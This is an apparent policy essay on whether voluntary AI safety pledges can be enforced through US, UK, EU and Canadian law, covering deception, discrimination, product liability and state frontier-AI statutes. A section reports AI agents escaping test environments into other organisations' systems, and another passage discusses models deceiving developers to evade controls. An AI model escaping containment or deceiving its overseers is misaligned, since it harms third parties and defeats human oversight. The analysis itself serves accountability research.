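None of the four pledges carries a penalty, so a company faces consequences for a harm only if a law applies. In the United States, a company that breaks a public promise may be illegally deceiving its customers. Where no law covers the broken promise, one has to cover the harm itself, as laws on discrimination, privacy and dangerous products do.

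Two cases in 2026 tested these routes. People used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other systems. Regulators handled both mainly under general laws on consumers, online platforms and personal data, and relied little on the companies' pledges. A job applicant whom a biased model ranks too low is in a weaker position, because the newest AI statutes mostly address catastrophe and Colorado has retreated from its own law, the main American exception.

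### Breaking a promise as deception

On the day of the White House commitments, O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* that the companies had agreed to some outside oversight without settling who would hold them accountable. The American law firm Kelley Drye argues in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce the promises under its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

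The FTC has done this with other voluntary promises. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. It also challenged companies that falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own principles.

Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes deception, in the legal sense, as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC therefore has to identify what the company communicated or left out, and show that it was both misleading and material.

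Vague wording only partly protects a company, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement makes. Kelley Drye considered two of the White House promises specific enough to enforce: to test for a list of risks and to report a system's capabilities and limitations. Promises that use words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave companies more room.

Suppose a developer sells employers a model for ranking job applicants without testing it for bias. The developer signed the White House text and announced on its website that it tests for bias. The FTC could compare that announcement with the company's test records and plausibly argue that an employer would choose a different model if it knew the truth.

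The second developer signed only the Seoul commitments, promising to test for "severe and novel threats", so the FTC would have no statement about bias to prove false. It could argue that the developer misled customers by omission, especially if the developer advertised the model as ready for recruitment. But the FTC would have to base that case on the advertising rather than the pledge.

The FTC can also act against *unfair* practices when a company has broken no promise. It must show substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The present commission seems reluctant to use this power against AI tools, judging by its treatment of Rytr, whose writing software could produce customer reviews. Under earlier leadership, the FTC had called the review service unfair because it could generate large numbers of reviews without regard for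 accuracy, and Rytr agreed to stop offering it.

The FTC later reopened the case and set the order aside, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of the law and that keeping the order would burden innovation. If the FTC will not hold a developer responsible for how others might misuse its tool, a specific public promise becomes more important.

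A promise about bias would still do little for the rejected applicant. The developer's customer is the employer, so a false statement deceives the employer. Individuals also cannot sue under the FTC Act. Kelley Drye points out that states have nearly identical consumer laws, and many of them allow private lawsuits, but the applicant would still have to explain how a statement she never read had misled her.

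### Discrimination, privacy and dangerous products

The applicant's best claim is against the employer. US law bans sex discrimination in hiring, including some practices that look neutral but disadvantage women without a good business reason. The employer is still liable if the discrimination came from its software.

Holding the software's maker liable is harder. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a supplier of screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The developer of a general-purpose language model is further removed from the hiring decision, since it may not know that an employer uses the model for hiring.

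Government help has also become scarcer. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules on practices that look neutral but have unequal effects, such as using a biased hiring model. The applicant can still sue, but she would have to find the pattern across many applications without a federal investigation to help her.

Privacy regulators have had more success without relying on the pledges. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that ten developers changed their data practices after pressure from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO then turned to AI agents, and its Richard Nevinson warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". This supports the participants in Canada's consultation who thought existing law could deal with privacy, at least where the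 regulator investigates.

Product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, covers a different set of harms. New EU rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Someone injured by a defective medical chatbot will not have to prove that its maker was careless. The rules compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but under their preamble, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

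Product liability law can cover some harms that none of the four pledges mentions, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. Consumer law is another route. According to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

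Other laws can mostly handle privacy violations and physical injuries that a pledge leaves out. They are much less likely to handle discrimination, because victims usually cannot tell it has happened and developers are hard to hold legally responsible.

### The images made with Grok

In December 2025, xAI let all users of its chatbot, Grok, generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Grok also works inside X, Musk's social network. A stranger could take an ordinary photograph from someone's post, ask Grok to undress the person, and publish the result on X.

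The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Its safety framework of August 2025 covered malicious use, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control. It set no limits on sexual images. The Seoul text allowed this choice, and xAI had not signed the White House commitments with their general pledge to protect children. Nor had it joined the separate White House promises on image-based sexual abuse. A critic could call the framework inadequate, but could hardly accuse xAI of breaking a specific promise in it.

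Regulators had to find other grounds, and they found several.

| Authority | Law | Main question | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Did X assess and limit the risk of illegal images on its network? | Opened 12 January 2026; still open in October |
| ICO | UK data protection law | Did X and xAI use people's data lawfully and build in safeguards against harmful images? | Opened 3 February 2026 |
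| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its network? | Opened 26 January 2026; unresolved in early December |
| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | Did Musk's companies mislead consumers about safeguards? | Lawsuits filed 23 November 2026 |

Ofcom's investigation exposed a gap in British law. The Online Safety Act mainly regulates search engines, pornography sites and services on which users share material with each other, such as X. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok, where users interact only with the chatbot. It could examine only whether Grok needed age checks for pornography.

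Ofcom could therefore more easily pursue the network where the images spread than the company whose model made them. This gap mattered less because Musk owned both. If an independent developer had built the model and users had posted its images elsewhere, Ofcom might have had no power over the developer at all. The ICO's investigation covers both companies, because data protection law applies to anyone who processes a real person's photograph.

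Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court could order internet providers to block the site. In October, Ofcom paused its examination of X's duties to children, partly because X had fixed faults in its age checks, and concentrated on illegal content. It had not yet reached a provisional decision.

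The European case concerns X's assessment of its risks. Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026) identifies Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act as the basis for the case. These articles require very large platforms to identify and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists manipulated sexual images among the risks the Commission is examining.

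Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had published under this law mentioned Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough connected that X should have assessed it. The Seoul commitments also let companies choose which risks to assess, but under this law the Commission can punish X for the omission if it agrees with her.

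The American lawsuits come closest to enforcing a promise. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was an unlawful practice in itself. If a court accepts that argument, a state could act against a dangerous tool even when its maker has promised nothing about the danger.

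Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the companies removed standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to attract users. SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, replied that sexual images of children and images made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. Rankin reports that the company said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. The courts have not yet ruled on any of this.

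Victims can also try to sue. *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, brought a High Court claim that tests whether xAI is liable for sexualised images its users make. Her case may matter more to other victims than a fine would, because regulators do not normally pass the money from fines on to them.

In Britain, creating or requesting such an image of an adult without consent became a crime on 6 February 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule as much as it needed to enforce existing ones.

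Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The case supports the British government's view that other law could cover present harms, but only in the sense that such law exists. Ten months after the first investigations began, no regulator listed in the table had announced a penalty over the images.

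### Agents that left their test environments

The second case involved the kind of danger that narrow pledges are supposed to cover. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems, one of several such disclosures. Anthropic also disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Both companies' safety frameworks include cyberattacks and loss of control, so the pledges did cover this danger.

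In the United States, the main official inquiry came from a consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Walker (2026) reported on the investigation at the end of September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed sending OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for information.

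Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to Curi. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies, and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials would make sense if the agency is considering a deception case, since it would need to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what happened in their tests. A safety framework that promised close monitoring could also become evidence. The FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

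Deception law is poorly suited to this harm, because the organisations whose systems the agents entered were not necessarily customers, and customers who read reassuring marketing may not have been harmed. The main US hacking statute may not help much either, since it covers intentional break-ins and rules out lawsuits under it for negligently designed software. An organisation seeking compensation would probably have to sue for ordinary negligence.

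The government has also acted outside consumer law. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced in October that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. This requirement resembles the White House promise to share information about dangerous capabilities.

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, Bloomberg reported on 4 December. Since August, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. But some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web.

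The Seoul commitments may turn out to be broader than the law on this point, because the promise to hold a model back covers development as well as deployment. No regulator can fine a company just for breaking that promise, but the Commission could fine one under the AI Act if the exemption does not apply.

### State laws on catastrophe and on discrimination

American states have turned parts of the voluntary texts into law and have divided the harms in much the same way. California, New York and Illinois regulate catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. Colorado's law addresses discrimination, and its governor signed it on 17 May 2024, four days before companies announced the Seoul commitments.

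| Law | Harm it defines | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | A published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk, in terms close to California's | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
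| Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and users of AI to prevent it | Replaced in May 2026, before it took effect |

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

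Under this definition, hiring bias would almost never count, because a biased model can harm millions of applicants without killing or physically injuring anyone, and the losses come from many separate decisions rather than one incident. The images made with Grok would not count either, despite their number.

Under SB 53's definition, a company can no longer decide, as it could under the Seoul commitments, that biological weapons fall outside its idea of a severe risk. The law also makes the company's own framework enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. They also found that discretionary phrases such as "may consider" make it hard to judge whether a company has kept its commitments, and a court would face the same difficulty.

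Another provision of SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A California official who thinks a company lied about its tests for weapons risks therefore doesn't have to show that a consumer relied on the lie. The law has no equivalent ban on lies about bias tests, so an official would have to use ordinary consumer law. Even a framework that voluntarily covers discrimination might not help the official, since the law requires frameworks only for catastrophic risks.

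California's law may also let warnings of the disasters it is meant to prevent go unreported. Developers generally have to report a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone might fall outside both rules.

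Laws in New York and Illinois add some useful checks. New York's allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An auditor could discover before anyone is harmed that a company had skipped its weapons-risk tests, which is closer to accountability than a fine after a disaster.

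Colorado's 2024 law defined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact, to the disadvantage of people with a protected characteristic such as sex, race or disability. It covered important decisions about employment, housing, health care and lending. Developers of systems for such decisions had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, and had to tell businesses using the systems about known risks. The law also placed duties on those businesses.

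The law would have helped the rejected applicant considerably. It applied to both the developer and the user of the hiring system, and it covered results as well as intentions. Only the state attorney general could enforce it, so she could not have sued under it, but the attorney general could have demanded the developer's records and looked for the pattern that she could not see.

Colorado's legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people that an automated system influenced a decision, explaining bad outcomes and offering human review. An explanation could help the applicant discover that a model had ranked her, but developers would no longer have a general duty to prevent discrimination.

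### Federal pressure on Colorado's approach

The federal government has opposed state AI laws in general and singled out rules on discrimination. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that aimed to limit state regulation of AI. It criticised Colorado's law on the grounds that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also told the FTC to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models (FTC, 2026).

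On 1 July 2026, the FTC published a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier AI work had mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what AI could do. The proposal instead treats some changes to a model's answers as deception. The FTC reasons that users expect accuracy, so a company that secretly steers its model towards another goal misleads them.

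Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* reports that the FTC used Colorado's 2024 law as an example because it required companies to avoid output that might lead to "disparate impacts". Under this theory, a developer that adjusted its hiring model to rank women fairly might have to defend itself against a charge of deceiving employers. The power the FTC could use to enforce a promise to reduce bias could also discourage a company from reducing it.

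A public promise might protect the developer from a claim of deception. If a company has told employers that it tests and corrects its model for bias, they can hardly claim that the correction surprised them. A company that signed the White House text and repeated it to customers would have a better defence than one that signed only the Seoul text and corrected its model quietly. This is an inference from the test for deception, and no court has decided the point.

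The proposal may not have much legal force. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what major AI providers tell their users and concluded that the FTC may have no suitable statement to base a case on. It also argued that federal law does not displace state AI laws, because a company can generally obey both those laws and the FTC Act. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC statement on AI bias lacks conviction* (2026) takes a similar view of displacement and reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop an earlier attempt to restrict state AI laws.

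Even a weak legal threat can influence a legislature that is deciding whether to keep a law. Colorado replaced its law before the FTC published the proposal, so the proposal cannot have caused the change. But the president's order had already made the federal position clear by then.

By contrast, SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information. It does not tell them what a model should say about job applicants, so the president's objection to altered outputs applies less directly to it. His order was broad enough to threaten laws like SB 53 too, but discrimination rules were the easier target.

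### The European code and Canada's missing bill

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, shows the same narrowing, though with a less severe result. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models and requires signatories to write frameworks much like those promised at Seoul.

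The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers should assess, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN, loss of control and manipulation. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a second list of risks for developers to consider. The final code kept four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

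Discrimination still appears in the final text, in an appendix of examples that developers should use when looking for other systemic risks. The appendix also mentions privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. A signatory must consider whether its model creates such risks, and must assess and reduce any it finds to be systemic in the same way as the four compulsory risks.

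This is a reasonable compromise between the Hiroshima code's long list and the Seoul commitments' lack of one. The company decides first, but the Commission can ask how it reached its decision. xAI signed the safety chapter in July 2025, months before the Grok images spread, and the text gave such images as an example. But the Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, when its powers began.

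The AI Act's rules on hiring do not depend on the code. They classify recruitment software as "high-risk" and require its providers to examine their data for bias, among other duties. The EU postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, in the same package of amendments that contained the ban on tools that undress people. An applicant in Paris is therefore promised firmer protection than one in Denver, but will have to wait another year for it.

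Canada never passed a statute of this kind to cover the harms named in its voluntary code. The House of Commons approved Bill C-27, which contained the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in principle in April 2023. The bill died in 2025, and MLT Aikins explains that a new Parliament would have to start again. The bill would have required those responsible for high-impact systems to reduce the risk of "biased output", a phrase the code also uses in its testing measure.

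The code's duty to test for bias has therefore remained voluntary, although ministers had presented it as an interim step towards a binding one. Ordinary human rights and privacy laws still apply. MLT Aikins suggests that companies buying AI can also use the code to judge suppliers, even those that never signed it. An employer could write the bias test into its contract and sue a developer that skipped it. This may be the most practical way to enforce the code, but it works only if the employer cares enough about bias to ask for the test.

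### Who was left without a remedy

The split did the most harm to people who face discrimination, though mainly through the laws that followed. Naming bias in the Seoul text would not have given the rejected applicant a right to compensation. But when states later wrote safety frameworks into law, they adopted a tool that companies had built for severe risks, so the duties to publish, report and submit to audits covered only those risks. Lawmakers could have chosen differently, as Colorado's did. Colorado's law predated the Seoul commitments, so the split cannot explain why it failed to survive. Federal hostility and fears about the cost to business are more likely reasons.

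The women and children in the Grok images had better legal protection than a reader of the pledge would expect. Several laws already covered the images, and new ones followed within a year, but the investigations began after the images had spread. A promise to test the editing tool before release, with a deadline and published results, might have exposed the danger earlier.

People who might die in a catastrophe gained the most from the narrow approach. Compensation can't help them once they are dead, so published frameworks, incident reports and audits serve them better than lawsuits would. The agent incidents showed that these protections are still incomplete, but California and the EU now require some of what the companies had only promised at Seoul, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027.

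The companies also benefited, because large developers now have fairly clear duties on a short list of dangers and considerable freedom on the rest. Deception law adds to that advantage because it punishes broken promises but rarely punishes companies for saying nothing. Cohere and NVIDIA, which named discrimination in their frameworks, gave regulators more to check than competitors that never mentioned it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise nothing about bias. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by requiring every large developer to publish its bias tests, as California already requires for assessments of catastrophic risk.
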